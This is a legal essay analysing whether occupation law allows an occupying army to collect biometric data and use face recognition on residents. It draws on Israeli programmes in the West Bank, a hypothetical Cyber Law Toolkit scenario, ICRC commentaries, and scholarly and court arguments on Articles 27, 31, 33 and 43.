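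Most states have not commented on military biometrics, and those who argue that the law permits it could try to treat this silence as acceptance. But the International Law Commission, the UN body that works on codifying international law, said in its 2018 conclusions on customary law that a failure to react is evidence of acceptance only if states were in a position to react and the circumstances called for it. Few governments could have objected in 2020 to an app that the Washington Post revealed in 2021, or in early 2024 to an upload that became public in November 2026, so their silence while these programmes were secret does not amount to consent.

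Few object to the American manual's rule on identification documents, which reflects what occupiers have long done. But the rule was written for a paper that a resident carries and shows on request. A biometric template in an army database can be used without the resident's knowledge, can be matched against images from a camera across the street, and may still exist after the army has left. Whether the power to require identity papers includes the power to collect biometrics depends on the text of the Hague Regulations and the Convention.

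## Does occupation law allow an occupier to register and identify everyone?

An occupier can make a serious legal case for registering everyone in the territory it holds. It has to govern that territory, and residents struggle to prove their age, inherit a house or collect a pension if the government has no record of them. It also has to keep order among civilians, some of whom may be planning to attack its soldiers. Article 43 of the Hague Regulations and Articles 27 and 64 of the Fourth Geneva Convention all give it authority for this work, and none of these articles applies only to suspects.

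### Where the power comes from

Article 43 requires an occupier to take "all the measures in his power" to restore and ensure public order and civil life, as far as possible. English versions often say "public order and safety", but Talbot, in *Automating occupation*, prefers the wider "civil life" because the authentic French text refers to *l'ordre et la vie publics*. Civil life includes schools, courts and population records as well as policing.

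An occupier can breach Article 43 by doing too little. In 2005 the ICJ found that Uganda, which occupied the Ituri district of eastern Congo, had a duty to protect the inhabitants from violence, including by other armed groups. An occupier in Uganda's position could fairly argue that it can't protect residents from armed groups if it can't identify people.

Article 27 of the Convention is the most direct source of an occupier's power to register people. It begins with the rights of protected persons, but its last paragraph lets the parties take "measures of control and security" that are "necessary as a result of the war". The mild examples in the ICRC's 1958 Commentary include making people register with the police, report to them regularly and carry identity cards. Harsher ones include closing areas and forbidding people to move house without permission, and the harshest are assigned residence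 and internment. The Commentary leaves the choice largely to the occupier, as long as the measures do not affect people's fundamental rights.

Omar Yousef Shehabi, a legal scholar, examines this paragraph in *The Rights to Privacy and Data Protection in Armed Conflict* (2022), a book from CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre. He reads the Commentary as making "necessary" in Article 27 a looser standard than military necessity, which allows only what a legitimate military aim requires and the law does not otherwise forbid. He also accepts an analogy between identity cards and technologies that identify who may enter an area and who poses a risk. His chapter is very critical of Israeli surveillance, which makes his concession somewhat more credible.

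Article 64 also allows an occupier to impose legal rules that are essential to carry out its duties under the Convention, to maintain orderly government, or to protect itself, its forces and its administration. It could rely on this power to order every adult to enrol. But "essential" is stricter than "necessary", and Article 65 requires the occupier to publish any penal rule in the residents' own language before it takes effect, so it could not use Article 64 to punish people for avoiding a database that it kept secret.

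The treaties also leave a gap that helps the occupier. According to *Data Protection in Humanitarian Action*, an analysis on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, humanitarian law protects people only from certain harms that may follow when they lose control of their personal data. It gives them no right to that control as such. Zwanenburg likewise noted in the Lieber Institute's *Biometrics on the Battlefield* (2020) that humanitarian law consists mainly of prohibitions.

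The argument that an army may do whatever the law doesn't forbid is weaker for an occupier than for an army in battle, because an occupier's powers are limited. An occupier should be able to name the article that allows a measure, and it can do so for a basic population register.

### Can the law require an army to identify people?

In *Know Thy Enemy*, Zwanenburg (2021) makes the most detailed argument that humanitarian law supports biometric collection. He points out that armies already have duties to identify people. A state that holds prisoners of war or civilian internees must run an information bureau, and under Article 138 of the Convention its records must make it possible to identify a protected person exactly, so that people do not disappear in custody. Armies must also record information that could identify the dead and, under Additional Protocol I, search for people the other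 side has reported missing. Biometrics could help with all of this. He adds that the security measures in Article 27 arguably include biometric enrolment, as long as the occupier respects people's fundamental rights.

Zwanenburg relied on this work in 2026 to support his statement that armies must sometimes gather information on the enemy's population. The duties he had identified are much narrower. They concern people who have been captured or interned, have gone missing or have died, and none requires an army to register civilians living at home. The state practice he cites, from American detention doctrine and a Norwegian military manual, also concerns people in custody.

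A duty to identify people does not justify collecting every kind of data about them, even when they are in custody. Zwanenburg quotes the ICRC's 2020 Commentary on the Third Geneva Convention, which concludes that the duty to register prisoners of war does not justify taking DNA from all of them. The army needs a specific purpose for taking it. The comparison with face recognition is imperfect because taking DNA requires material from the body and is therefore more invasive than taking a photograph. Still, a duty to identify people seems unlikely to justify enrolling every resident of a city in a face recognition system if it does not justify taking DNA from every prisoner in a camp.

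Leah West, a law professor who served in Afghanistan as a Canadian army officer, has a different argument for a duty to use the technology. Additional Protocol I requires anyone planning an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not a civilian, and what is feasible depends on the equipment available. In the Lieber Institute's *Privacy vs. Precaution in Future Armed Conflict* (2022), West argues that an army that has supplied its forces with drones or face recognition generally has to use them where that makes military sense and would reduce harm to civilians. If a drone crew believes that a man leaving a house is an enemy commander, and it has the commander's photograph and a reliable way to compare the faces, firing without checking may be unlawful.

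West relies on a rule about attacks, but an occupier mostly does policing. A soldier at a checkpoint can ask for an identity card, ask questions and wait for answers, so he has less need of a machine to avoid a fatal mistake. The drone crew needs a picture of the commander but not of the neighbours. West's argument therefore supports an accurate list of wanted people much better than it supports a database of everyone.

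Her point about precision partly applies to policing. If soldiers are looking for a man with a common name, comparing faces with his photograph could spare his namesakes an arrest. An occupier that can pick out individuals also has less reason to close a road or put a whole town under curfew, and those measures may harm residents far more than a photograph does. This is a good reason to prefer face recognition to collective restrictions, but only if the occupier lifts the restrictions instead of keeping them and adding cameras.

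West does not think an army's need for information overrides the privacy of an entire population. She argues, mainly from human rights law, that intrusions become harder to justify as an army gains control and violence falls. An established occupier has a great deal of control, so her reasoning would restrict it more than an army still fighting its way into a city.

### From identity cards to a face database

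The 1958 Commentary's list of examples is not exhaustive, and an occupier can argue that a face database is a modern way to register people. The occupier already has the photographs from the identity cards. Central registers also predate the Commentary. In the German-occupied Netherlands, residents had to carry a card with a photograph and a fingerprint, and officials kept copies in a building in The Hague, which helped the German police to expose forgeries. British aircraft bombed the building in April 1944 to destroy the copies. When the ICRC's experts described registration as a mild measure in 1958, they knew how occupiers could abuse a register.

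Still, a clerk in The Hague needed a card, or at least a name, to verify someone's identity. A face database also allows identification, because the army can search it for the face of anyone who walks past a camera. People register themselves with the police, but soldiers can use the Blue Wolf app to enrol anyone they photograph.

The purpose of a card can change, as it did with Israel's magnetic cards. According to CCDCOE, Israel introduced the cards in 1998 and later required Palestinians to have one to get a permit to work in Israel. It introduced biometric work permits and checks in Gaza from 1999 and in the West Bank from about 2005. Until 2007, Israel gave magnetic cards only to people approved by its internal security service. After that, it also gave them to people the service had not approved for work in Israel, so a card still identified its holder but no longer meant that the holder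 had passed a security check. By August 2019, the army had registered 450,000 West Bank Palestinians in its biometric database.

Issuing a card and searching a database are better understood as separate measures under Article 27, and an occupier has to show that each is necessary. The power to issue identity cards fairly clearly includes keeping a list of card holders and their photographs. It probably also covers storing a template on the card, so that a checkpoint can verify the holder. But verification doesn't require the army to be able to search every face in the territory. Israel's own identity card law is an example of an alternative. It made biometric cards compulsory for Israelis in 2017 but let them withdraw consent to the storage of their fingerprints.

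The residents of occupied territory have no vote on the occupier's orders, which is a reason to read its powers narrowly. A supporter could argue that an occupier responsible for public order should be able to search photographs from official documents, as police in many countries do. But those police usually act under laws that their own parliaments can change.

The ICRC's 2025 Commentary indirectly supports the narrower reading by applying a proportionality test to internees' biometrics. It's hard to see why residents at liberty should have less protection than internees, whom the occupier has individually judged to be a serious security risk.

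### How much evidence does "necessary" demand?

Article 27 sets no standard of proof, and the 1958 Commentary leaves the occupier a lot of discretion. But a measure that does nothing for security can't be necessary for it, so an occupier must have at least some reason to believe that enrolment improves security.

Judges have been willing to test such claims. In its 2004 opinion on the separation wall, the ICJ was not convinced that Israel needed its chosen route to achieve its security aims. In *Beit Sourik*, decided the same year, Israel's Supreme Court gave special weight to the army's military judgment about part of the same barrier. But it compared the route with alternatives and struck down most of the disputed section because a slightly less secure route would have harmed residents far less. A face database would be harder to review, because judges could follow the wall's route on a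 map, but the army holds nearly all the evidence about a database.

For biometric systems, Zwanenburg proposes asking whether other means would achieve the purpose, how accurate the system is, and how easily people could evade it. He takes these questions mainly from privacy and data protection law, but they are also a sensible way to decide what is "necessary" under Article 27.

If the aim is to find attackers, the army has to compare enrolling everyone with enrolling fewer people. American forces in Iraq traced fingerprints left on bombs, and this would be harder if the army enrolled only detainees and people who want to work on its bases. The army could still store each print and compare it with those of people it arrests later, but a match would take longer and might come after another attack.

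The American figures from Afghanistan do not show how much enrolling whole villages added, because they do not separate the resulting matches from those that came from prison records or vetting. An army with years of its own data could separate them. A commander may reasonably act on a guess in the first weeks of an occupation, but after a decade should be able to say how many attackers full enrolment found that a smaller database would have missed, and how many mistaken arrests of the kind reported in Gaza it led to.

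An occupier also has to say what the data is for. In 2019, COGAT, the Israeli military body that handles civil affairs in the occupied territory, launched an app that let Palestinians check the status of their permits. CCDCOE reports that users had to let COGAT use their information "for any purpose, including for security purposes", and that the app could read their contacts, photographs, files and location. When the pandemic closed the permit offices in March 2020, the app became the only way to check a permit. COGAT narrowed the terms after HaMoked, an Israeli rights group, petitioned the court, and in May the judges dismissed the petition as premature and theoretical. More than 50,000 Palestinians had downloaded the app by then. Terms like these are very hard to defend under Article 27, because nobody can judge whether data is necessary for "any purpose".

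Courts also disagree about whose security can justify registering and identifying people. Volunteer guards at West Bank settlements use an app called White Wolf to scan Palestinians' identity cards before letting them in. Article 64 mentions the security of the occupying power, its forces and its administration, but not that of settlers. Israel's Supreme Court held in *Mara'abe* (2005) that the duty to keep public order under Article 43 lets the army protect Israelis in the settlements, whether or not the settlements are lawful. But in 2024 the ICJ found that protecting unlawful settlements could not justify measures that treat Palestinians differently. Soldiers may still stop someone from attacking a settler, but on the ICJ's view, protecting the settlements can't justify a database that contains only Palestinians.

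### Why internment needs an individual decision

Article 78 sets a much higher standard for internment and assigned residence, which means ordering someone to live in a particular place. The occupier needs "imperative reasons of security" and must follow a regular procedure with a right of appeal. If the decision stands, a competent body must review it periodically, if possible every six months. The 1958 Commentary rules out collective decisions, so the authorities have to consider each person separately.

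Israel's Supreme Court applied Article 78 in *Ajuri* (2002), after the army ordered three relatives of suspected attackers to move from the West Bank to Gaza for two years. The judges let the army move two of them, who had themselves helped with the attacks. They held that the army could not move someone merely to deter others, and blocked the third transfer because what the man had done did not make him dangerous enough.

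The drafters required individual decisions for the two harshest measures, assigned residence and internment under Article 78, but not for milder ones such as registration. If Article 27 required the same procedure, an occupier would have to consider every resident's case before issuing an identity card, which would make the power to register residents almost useless. A general register is therefore not unlawful merely because it includes people who are not individually suspected of anything.

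This argument depends on registration remaining a mild measure. Suppose the face search at Checkpoint 56 in Hebron keeps a woman from leaving her neighbourhood. Nobody has formally ordered her to live in a particular place, so Article 78 probably doesn't apply. Yet she may be as confined as someone under such an order, and she has no written decision to appeal. The more a database controls where people can go, the less it resembles an identity card. If soldiers use a match to intern someone, Article 78 applies in full. The match may help them find a suspect, but someone still has to decide that he is dangerous.

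### After decades of occupation

Under Article 6 of the Convention, an occupier that still exercises the functions of government after the one-year limit remains bound by Articles 1 to 12, 27, 29 to 34, 47, 49, 51 to 53, 59, 61 to 77 and 143. These include the security powers in Article 27 and the legislative powers in Article 64, but not the duty in Article 78 to give internees an appeal. Read literally, Article 6 would let a long-term occupier keep its powers over residents after that duty ended.

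The ICJ read the one-year rule literally in its 2004 opinion but abandoned that reading in 2024. The rule doesn't apply between Russia and Ukraine, because both are parties to Additional Protocol I, which keeps the Convention in force until an occupation ends. The Hague Regulations have no time limit, so Article 43 applies throughout an occupation.

An occupier can argue that a long occupation increases the need for registration. People are born, marry and move, so a paper census from 1967 is of little use to a hospital or a bank today. Israel's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument about roads in *Jamayat Askan* (1983). It held that the army could plan for the population's changing needs during a long occupation, but not for Israel's own national, economic or social interests. An updated civil registry fits that reasoning, but a face search that serves the army's intelligence service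 has to be justified on security grounds instead.

Article 27 covers measures that are necessary as a result of the war, and much of the case for enrolling everyone is that an army in unfamiliar territory has no time to work out whom to suspect. That is a good argument in the first year, but after 59 years in the West Bank, Israel has had ample time to develop policing that concentrates on suspects. New violence can still create new security needs. But a long occupation does not widen the occupier's powers, so Israel would have to justify the database by present threats.

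In the same Lieber Institute article, West criticises armies that introduce face recognition at the height of a conflict and then keep or expand it as the fighting subsides. She wants them to decide before deployment who may use the system, how long they will keep the data, and what will happen to it when the conflict ends. Articles 27, 43 and 64 give an occupier powers only while it occupies, so an army that keeps its database after it leaves needs another legal basis for doing so.

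## Which rules of occupation law restrict what may be collected?

Even when an occupier has a genuine security need, other rules limit how it may question residents, punish them and take their belongings. None of these rules mentions personal data. Asaf Lubin (2020), a law professor and former Israeli intelligence analyst, found no explicit reference to privacy in the Hague Regulations, the Geneva Conventions or the Additional Protocols, and no real mention of it in the 161 rules that the ICRC identifies as customary. Lawyers who want to restrict biometric collection therefore have to argue from older terms such as "honour", "coercion" and "penalty".

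### An invented occupation

Grote's Scenario 35 for the Cyber Law Toolkit, published in September 2025, applies those words to a hypothetical case. The scenario is non-binding commentary, but governments do use the Toolkit. ComplexDiscovery's *Cyber Law Toolkit tests surveillance and data collection under occupation* (2026) reports that Austria, the Czech Republic and Costa Rica have credited it with helping them prepare their official positions on cyber law, and that its six partners include the ICRC, the US Naval War College and Wuhan University.

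In the scenario, State A occupies part of neighbouring State B after a war of several months. ComplexDiscovery describes the three programmes it then starts:

- **Internet interception.** A telecom company owned by State A reroutes the territory's internet traffic through its own servers, which capture, screen and store browsing histories, messages and calls.
- **Door-to-door collection.** Soldiers on patrol carry a phone app and have orders to identify as many residents as they can. An algorithm uses the results to give every inhabitant a security score.
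- **Checkpoint questioning.** Almost every day, soldiers stop residents, photograph them and ask about their work, relatives, politics, religion and sexual orientation. In the most heavily patrolled neighbourhoods, people begin to go out less and visit their families less often.

State A calls all of this "necessary security measures", but insurgent activity has not materially fallen, and some people in State A's security establishment doubt that the programmes help. According to a leaked internal note, the checkpoint stops are meant to make all residents "pay the price" for whatever the insurgents do.

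The door-to-door programme closely resembles what former Israeli soldiers have said about Blue Wolf and the security ratings in Wolf Pack. The leaked note has no known equivalent in Hebron or anywhere else. The invented facts about State A's results are also much clearer than anything outsiders know about a real army's results.

### Civil life and local law

Article 43 of the Hague Regulations both empowers and limits an occupier. Surveillance that stops people from visiting their parents damages the civil life that the occupier is supposed to protect. Grote therefore weighs residents' interests against State A's security and considers whether a less intrusive measure could credibly achieve the same aim. The checkpoint questioning partly fails this test because a person's sexual orientation has no clear link to security. The result is only "partial incompatibility", so State A could keep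 some of the programme if it narrowed the questions and the group of people it stops.

An occupier could object that Article 43 contains no such test. The article refers to "all the measures in his power", and lawyers have taken the search for the least intrusive option mainly from human rights law and from judgments such as *Beit Sourik*. This objection has some force against a strict version of the test, but less against the basic idea of weighing harm, because an occupier with a duty to restore civil life can hardly treat damage to it as irrelevant.

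The larger difficulty is proof. Grote explains on EJIL: Talk! that Article 43 protects personal data only to the extent that someone can show the processing disturbs everyday social and economic life more than the occupier's legitimate aims require. Daily checkpoint stops leave plenty of evidence, but secret interception leaves very little because residents who don't know about it don't change their behaviour. An army could therefore reduce the visible harm by replacing checkpoint questions with a hidden camera, even though it would learn more.

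Article 43 also requires an occupier to respect the laws already in force unless absolutely prevented. The Jordanian and Egyptian constitutions, which applied in the West Bank and Gaza when the occupation began, protected privacy. Waters (2019), who had left the Israeli army as a captain three years earlier, relied on this duty to argue that the collection practices described by the Unit 8200 veterans violated that protection without any military necessity. Shehabi summarises the argument in the CCDCOE book edited by Buchan and Lubin (2022).

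Shehabi answers that properly regulated surveillance could equally be a lawful way to restore order, consistent with the same constitutional right. His answer works for a database of wanted men with rules on access, but it does little to justify collecting the kind of private secrets the veterans described. A more basic weakness in Waters's argument is that residents' protection would depend on what their former government had put in its constitution.

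### Respect for the person, honour and family

Article 27 of the Fourth Geneva Convention entitles protected persons to respect for "their persons, their honour, their family rights", their religion, and their manners and customs. For questions about digital privacy or facial recognition, the ICRC refers military lawyers and judges to its updated Commentary on this article.

On the broad reading, respect for the person includes respect for private life. The ICRC's experts gave this reading some support in 1958, when they wrote that respect for the person covers "all the rights of the individual". In *What militaries need to know about data protection*, Argren also finds elements of both privacy and data protection in the law of armed conflict, and argues that states must protect each separately in wartime.

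The drafting history is the best reason to doubt that the Fourth Geneva Convention protects privacy. The UN General Assembly had included privacy in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in December 1948, eight months before states adopted the Convention, so the drafters knew the word and did not use it. Shehabi adds that they narrowly voted down a preamble that referred to human rights. "Family rights" originally meant protection for the home, for marriage, and for the bond between parents and children. He suggests that the term could possibly be read as the equivalent of "privacy" and "family" in later human rights treaties, but he doubts that the history supports this reading.

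The narrow reading protects a person's moral integrity and the ability to lead an ordinary social and family life. Lawyers who rely on this reading need to show that surveillance affects how people live. Grote suggests, for example, showing that it leads people to censor themselves, so that they no longer follow their own customs.

In Scenario 35, State A's internet interception breaches Article 27 on the broad reading. Some of the article's rights, such as humane treatment, allow no limits. An occupier may limit most of the rights for security reasons, but it may not take away their core. Bulk access to everyone's private messages takes away the core of the right to private life. According to ComplexDiscovery, the interception also breaches the article on the narrow reading, because any interference must still be necessary and not arbitrary, and an indiscriminate programme meets neither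 requirement.

This last step depends heavily on the invented facts. State A can say little to show that the programme is necessary, because insurgent activity has not fallen and its own officials have doubts. If attacks had halved after the interception began, a lawyer who accepted the narrow reading would find it much harder to call the programme unnecessary.

The finding also applies less easily to a face scan than to an intercepted message. A message can reveal an illness, an affair or a political opinion, while a single face template reveals almost nothing beyond who someone is, and people show their faces to strangers every day. But a year of matches from cameras across a city can reveal where a man prays and whose house he visits at night. Article 27 is therefore a stronger argument against keeping the record of matches than against taking the first photograph.

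Article 27's protection of honour may be a better basis than its protection of the person for safeguarding the files linked to someone's face. Shehabi points out that "honour" has the same meaning there as in the Third Geneva Convention, where the ICRC's experts took it to cover "any violation of secrets of a personal nature". This is probably the closest that the traditional law comes to a rule on sensitive data. It would cover a file on someone's debts or sexuality, but not their face in a public street, which is not secret. However, the experts were writing about prisoners of war and were mainly concerned with disclosure and insult.

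In its updated Commentary on the Third Convention, the ICRC accepted "limited, well-regulated and well-managed video surveillance" in prisoner-of-war camps, which may prevent escapes, suicides and violence, but regarded constant filming of all prisoners as disproportionate. If that is true of captured soldiers, civilians at liberty should have at least as strong a claim against constant filming of a whole town. The comparison is imperfect, because a camp camera, unlike a street camera, may record people where they sleep and wash. Shehabi notes that the ICRC cited no authority for these standards, and that critics accuse it of giving too little weight to what armies actually do.

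Article 27 also protects people from "public curiosity". The traditional example is an army parading its captives, but Grote reads the phrase to cover sharing identifiable images with anyone who has no need to see them. On that reading, soldiers who post pictures of residents online would clearly violate the article. Volunteer guards at a settlement might also violate it if White Wolf showed them more of a Palestinian's file than they needed to decide whether to open the gate. The phrase less clearly covers uploading photographs to a company's server, because storing a picture for the army does not expose anyone to the public.

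### Treating some residents worse than others

According to Amnesty International, the databases behind Red Wolf contain data only on Palestinians. The obvious objection is that Article 27 requires an occupier to treat all protected persons with the same consideration, "without any adverse distinction based, in particular, on race, religion or political opinion".

However, the clause compares protected persons only with one another, and Israeli settlers are not protected persons. The list also omits nationality, understandably, since security measures against enemy nationals distinguish by nationality almost by definition. An occupier can therefore argue that a database of only the occupied population is a normal measure under the Convention. The words "in particular" leave the list open to other grounds, but they do not add settlers to the comparison.

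Article 75 of Additional Protocol I lists more prohibited grounds of discrimination than Article 27, including national origin and "political or other opinion". Shehabi stresses that it also protects non-religious convictions, so an occupier may not arrest someone merely for holding them. But the article bans discrimination only in applying its own guarantees, such as humane treatment and fair trials, and these do not include control over one's data. Shehabi considers that the gap between Israel's protection of settlers' data and of Palestinians' data has become systemic discrimination, given that the occupation has no end in sight. He relies on the right to equal treatment in human rights law, which is a firmer basis than Article 27.

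Article 27 is more useful against unequal treatment within the occupied population. Suppose State A's algorithm lowers a woman's security score because she belongs to a lawful party that opposes the occupation, and soldiers then hold her at every checkpoint. The soldiers are treating her worse than her neighbours because of her political opinion. Grote cites the European Court of Human Rights' 2025 judgment against Russia as evidence that occupiers have systematically gathered data on residents' political views.

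The occupier's best reply is that a score measures danger, and that some political groups have armed wings. The occupier may treat a member of an armed group differently from other residents, but the reply fails if a person's score falls because of their beliefs rather than their actions. Recording a person's politics probably doesn't breach the clause, which is about treatment, but an army that collects opinions for a security score has to explain how it will use them other than to treat people differently.

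### Coercion to obtain information

Article 31 of the Convention prohibits an occupier from using "physical or moral coercion" against protected persons, "in particular to obtain information from them or from third parties". Article 44 of the Hague Regulations is much narrower. It prohibits forcing residents to give information about the other side's army or its means of defence. Even so, Germany, Russia and several other states entered reservations to it in 1907.

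Article 31's ban on coercion might cover face scans. A face template is information, the army gets it from the person's body, and a resident who has to pass a checkpoint to reach work cannot really refuse. The ICRC's 1958 Commentary supports a broad reading of coercion that includes indirect pressure, such as taking away ration cards or jobs. The article may apply even if a face does not count as information, because the ban is general and the words "in particular" make obtaining information only its leading example.

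But the strongest objection comes from the same Commentary, which reads Article 31 with an unspoken reservation that an occupier may use force to carry out measures the Convention allows, including measures of control and security. Without this reservation, a soldier could not order anyone to show an identity card. So if Article 27 allows a particular scan, Article 31 probably doesn't prohibit the ordinary compulsion needed to carry it out.

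The European Court of Human Rights considered a similar question in *Saunders v United Kingdom* (1996), a case about suspects' right not to incriminate themselves. The court said the right protects a suspect's statements but generally not material that exists independently of the suspect's will, such as blood or tissue for DNA tests. A face is more like a blood sample than a statement. The analogy is not exact, because the right against self-incrimination ensures a fair trial, while Article 31 protects civilians from an enemy army. But it suggests that lawyers will struggle to argue that photographing people amounts to forcing them to talk.

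Compelled answers are a much clearer case. When State A's soldiers ask residents about their relatives and their politics, and residents fear the consequences of staying silent, the soldiers are obtaining information from them and about third parties. The findings that ComplexDiscovery reports for the checkpoint programme rest on other articles, but Article 31 seems to fit it at least as well. Article 44 would also apply if soldiers forced a resident of an occupied Ukrainian town to say where Ukrainian troops were. When a soldier unlocks a phone by holding it up to its owner's face, the scan gives access to years of messages, which makes it far more like an interrogation.

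Article 31 also applies to how an army uses the information it collects. Shehabi reasons that if an occupier may not extract information through coercion, it may not recruit informers that way either. Blackmailing a gay man into informing on his neighbours, as the Unit 8200 veterans said Israel did, is therefore already illegal. But Shehabi argues that collecting the secret might be lawful at first sight, even though using it for blackmail is not. An occupier would claim that armed groups can more easily recruit people with debts or affairs, just as governments refuse security clearances to applicants with the same problems.

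Grote reaches the opposite result in a scenario with almost the same facts, because she finds no clear link between security and questions about sexual orientation. Her view is more convincing. Unlike a villager, an applicant for a security clearance has chosen to seek access to state secrets. The argument from vulnerability would also justify keeping a file on every weakness of every resident. An army that systematically collects material useful for blackmail gives observers good reason to suspect that it intends to use it.

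### Collective punishment and intimidation

Article 50 of the Hague Regulations prohibits a "general penalty" on the population for individuals' acts for which it cannot be regarded as jointly responsible. Article 33 of the Convention drops the reference to joint responsibility. It forbids punishing anyone for an offence they did not personally commit and prohibits collective penalties and "all measures of intimidation or of terrorism".

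Lawyers generally count harassment and administrative sanctions as penalties, along with fines and prison sentences, so daily stops and intrusive questions can qualify. Grote writes on EJIL: Talk! that data processing could amount to collective punishment if it restricts people's freedom or comfort and the occupier intends it to punish them.

Intent is usually the difficult part of establishing collective punishment. In 2008 the Special Court for Sierra Leone held that the crime requires an intention to punish a group for something that some of its members did, or that the perpetrator believed they did. The judges distinguished this from targeting people because of who they are. By that standard, enrolling every Palestinian in Hebron simply because they are Palestinian looks more like discrimination than punishment.

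According to ComplexDiscovery, the analysis of Scenario 35 uses three signs of punitive intent: the army selects people without individual suspicion, the length and severity of the measure fit a punitive purpose, and the measure follows particular acts by civilians in a way that looks like retaliation. State A's checkpoint programme covers everyone and has no end date, and the leaked note ties it to insurgent attacks. Under this analysis, the in-person collection most likely amounts to collective punishment.

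That conclusion would be hard to sustain without the note. Any census also covers people whom nobody suspects, and a permanent identity card also has no end date. The failure to reduce attacks and the doubts of State A's officials suggest that the programme is useless, but armies often keep running useless programmes that they sincerely believe in. The questions about sexual orientation are humiliating and unnecessary, but they do not show that State A is responding to an attack. Only the note connects what insurgents did to what everyone else has to endure. According to the analysis itself, punitive intent would be hard to find in a transparent and tightly limited programme.

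In a real case, the timing of the scans could serve as evidence in place of the note. If soldiers tripled the number of face scans in one village the morning after an attack, left the next village alone, and stopped once somebody handed over a suspect, the pattern would look like retaliation. Biometric systems normally record when and where each search took place, so the army's own logs could be used to prove or disprove that the scans were retaliation.

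An occupier may also claim that it wants to deter or pressure someone, not to punish. Israel's Supreme Court has long accepted deterrence as a justification for demolishing the family homes of attackers. *On prisoners, family life and collective punishment* (2021) examines a related 2019 decision, in which the court upheld a ban on family visits to prisoners from Gaza affiliated with Hamas. Israel had adopted the ban to help press Hamas into exchanging prisoners for missing Israeli civilians and the bodies of soldiers. If a court accepts that reasoning, an occupier could defend burdensome checks on a whole town as pressure on the insurgents who live there. But such checks would put pressure on people who have done nothing, which Article 33 was written to prevent.

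The ban on intimidation avoids part of this problem because it does not require an earlier offence. Soldiers in Hebron say they had orders to demonstrate the army's presence, which suggests intimidation more than punishment. The French text of Article 27, which is as authoritative as the English, also expressly protects people from intimidation. Shehabi asks when photographing people without their consent, as soldiers do with Blue Wolf, stops being a legitimate security measure and becomes intimidation or humiliation. He leaves the answer to the context.

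Police in most countries patrol visibly to discourage crime, and few people would call that intimidation. An army may do the same. A measure counts as intimidation only if its purpose is to frighten residents in general, and an order to show presence is ambiguous evidence of that purpose. The evidence would be much stronger if soldiers had instructions to wake families at night for photographs that the army already had.

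### Is a face or a file property?

Under Article 46 of the Hague Regulations, an occupier must respect private property and may not confiscate it. Article 53 lets the occupier take the occupied state's movable property if it can be used for military operations. The occupier may also seize private equipment for transmitting news, but must return it and settle compensation when peace is made.

If personal data were private property, collecting it without consent could be confiscation, and the ban on confiscation has no security exception. Scenario 35's analysis concludes that the collected data probably does not qualify as private property, intellectual property or any other protected digital asset under the Regulations. That conclusion makes sense because confiscation takes something away from its owner, whereas photographing a woman's face or copying her messages does not. The duty to return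 seized equipment would also make little sense for a biometric template, because returning a copy changes nothing unless the army deletes its own.

Treating data as property could even leave residents worse off. Their own government's population, tax and passport records hold much of the most useful data about them. If those records were the state's movable property, the property right would belong to the government rather than to the residents, and an occupying army could argue that Article 53 entitled it to take the records because lists of names, addresses and faces are useful for military operations.

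States disagree about whether data is an "object", and the answer affects whether deleting civilian data in a cyber operation can break the rules on attacks. UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, divides national positions into restrictive and expansive ones. Neither position determines whether an occupier may copy a database, because a state could consider a hospital's records an object that nobody may attack and still deny that a patient owns them.

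Property law does protect the equipment. A soldier who takes a resident's phone has seized private property, and Article 53 probably applies to phones, cables and servers because they transmit news. State A may therefore be able to take over a telecom company's exchange temporarily, if it pays compensation later. That power does not extend to reading everyone's messages, and whether State A may do so depends on Article 27. Property law is even less useful against spyware, which can infect a phone while its owner keeps it. In 2021 investigators checked the phones of 75 people who worked for civil society organisations in the West Bank and found that someone had hacked six of the phones with Pegasus, a program made by the Israeli company NSO.

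### Constant care

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires armies conducting military operations to take "constant care" to spare civilians and civilian objects. Lubin has proposed extending this duty to civilians' data. Planners would then have to consider how an operation might harm people's information as well as their bodies and houses, and reduce that harm where they could. In the book Lubin edited with Buchan, Eliza Watt discusses the same duty in connection with drones that watch an area for long periods.

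The proposal has some advantages. The word "constant" implies a duty that continues beyond the moment of attack, and nothing in the sentence limits that duty to physical injury. The duty would also apply before anyone had suffered a provable harm, which would fill the gap that secret surveillance leaves in Articles 27 and 43.

Its main weakness is the phrase "military operations". The ICRC's 1987 Commentary on the Protocol defines these as activities armed forces carry out with a view to combat, and the article's title is "Precautions in attack". Renewing a work permit has no connection with combat, and scanning a commuter's face usually has very little. The objection about physical harm comes from the purpose of this part of the law. Robin Geiß and Henning Lahmann, whom Shehabi quotes, describe existing humanitarian law as concerned at its core with "the physical effects of armed conflict".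 Their examples in *Protection of Data in Armed Conflict* (2021) include financial damage from leaked data, which a traditional reading can miss.

Shehabi reports that Lubin considers Israel's checkpoints administrative and bureaucratic rather than military, and therefore wants data protection principles to apply there. If Lubin is right, constant care is less likely to apply to checkpoints, which makes the problem worse for him. Shehabi disagrees and sees checkpoints as military by nature, because an army uses them to exercise its power to restrict the movement of enemy civilians. Shehabi's view would help to classify checkpoints as military operations, but they would still lack a connection to combat.

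The argument for applying the duty of constant care is most persuasive when biometric data is used in an attack. If an army uses face recognition to build a list of people to kill, an error in the database can cause the physical harm that Article 57 of Additional Protocol I is meant to prevent, so careful planners would have to check the data. Israel and the United States have not joined the Protocol, unlike Russia and Ukraine, but the duty is widely regarded as customary law.

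### How much guidance is left?

Talbot concludes in *Automating occupation* that occupation law gives "flexible, but incomplete" rules for surveillance. The law recognises the occupier's right to conduct surveillance for security reasons and requires the occupier to consider residents' interests, but it defines those interests imprecisely. He therefore turns to human rights law for the missing tests.

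Shehabi agrees with much of this. He concludes that occupation law does not prohibit mass surveillance as such, and that deciding when it goes beyond a legitimate security measure is a policy judgment. But while Talbot treats the gaps as ones other law can fill, Shehabi doubts that more rules on data would help much. Modern privacy rules rely on a legislature, an agency that handles data and a regulator that supervises it, but in an occupation a military commander holds nearly all of that power.

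Shehabi's best evidence is the history of Israel's permit system, which he takes from the scholar Yael Berda. Lawyers pressed Israel to publish its criteria for banning Palestinians from entering the country. Israel did so, and the criteria met ordinary standards of administrative fairness, but the army and the security services kept almost all their discretion. The main change was that officials lost some of their freedom to make exceptions, which had sometimes helped individuals. Shehabi worries that a large bureaucracy for lawful surveillance would similarly make an occupation look normal without restraining it.

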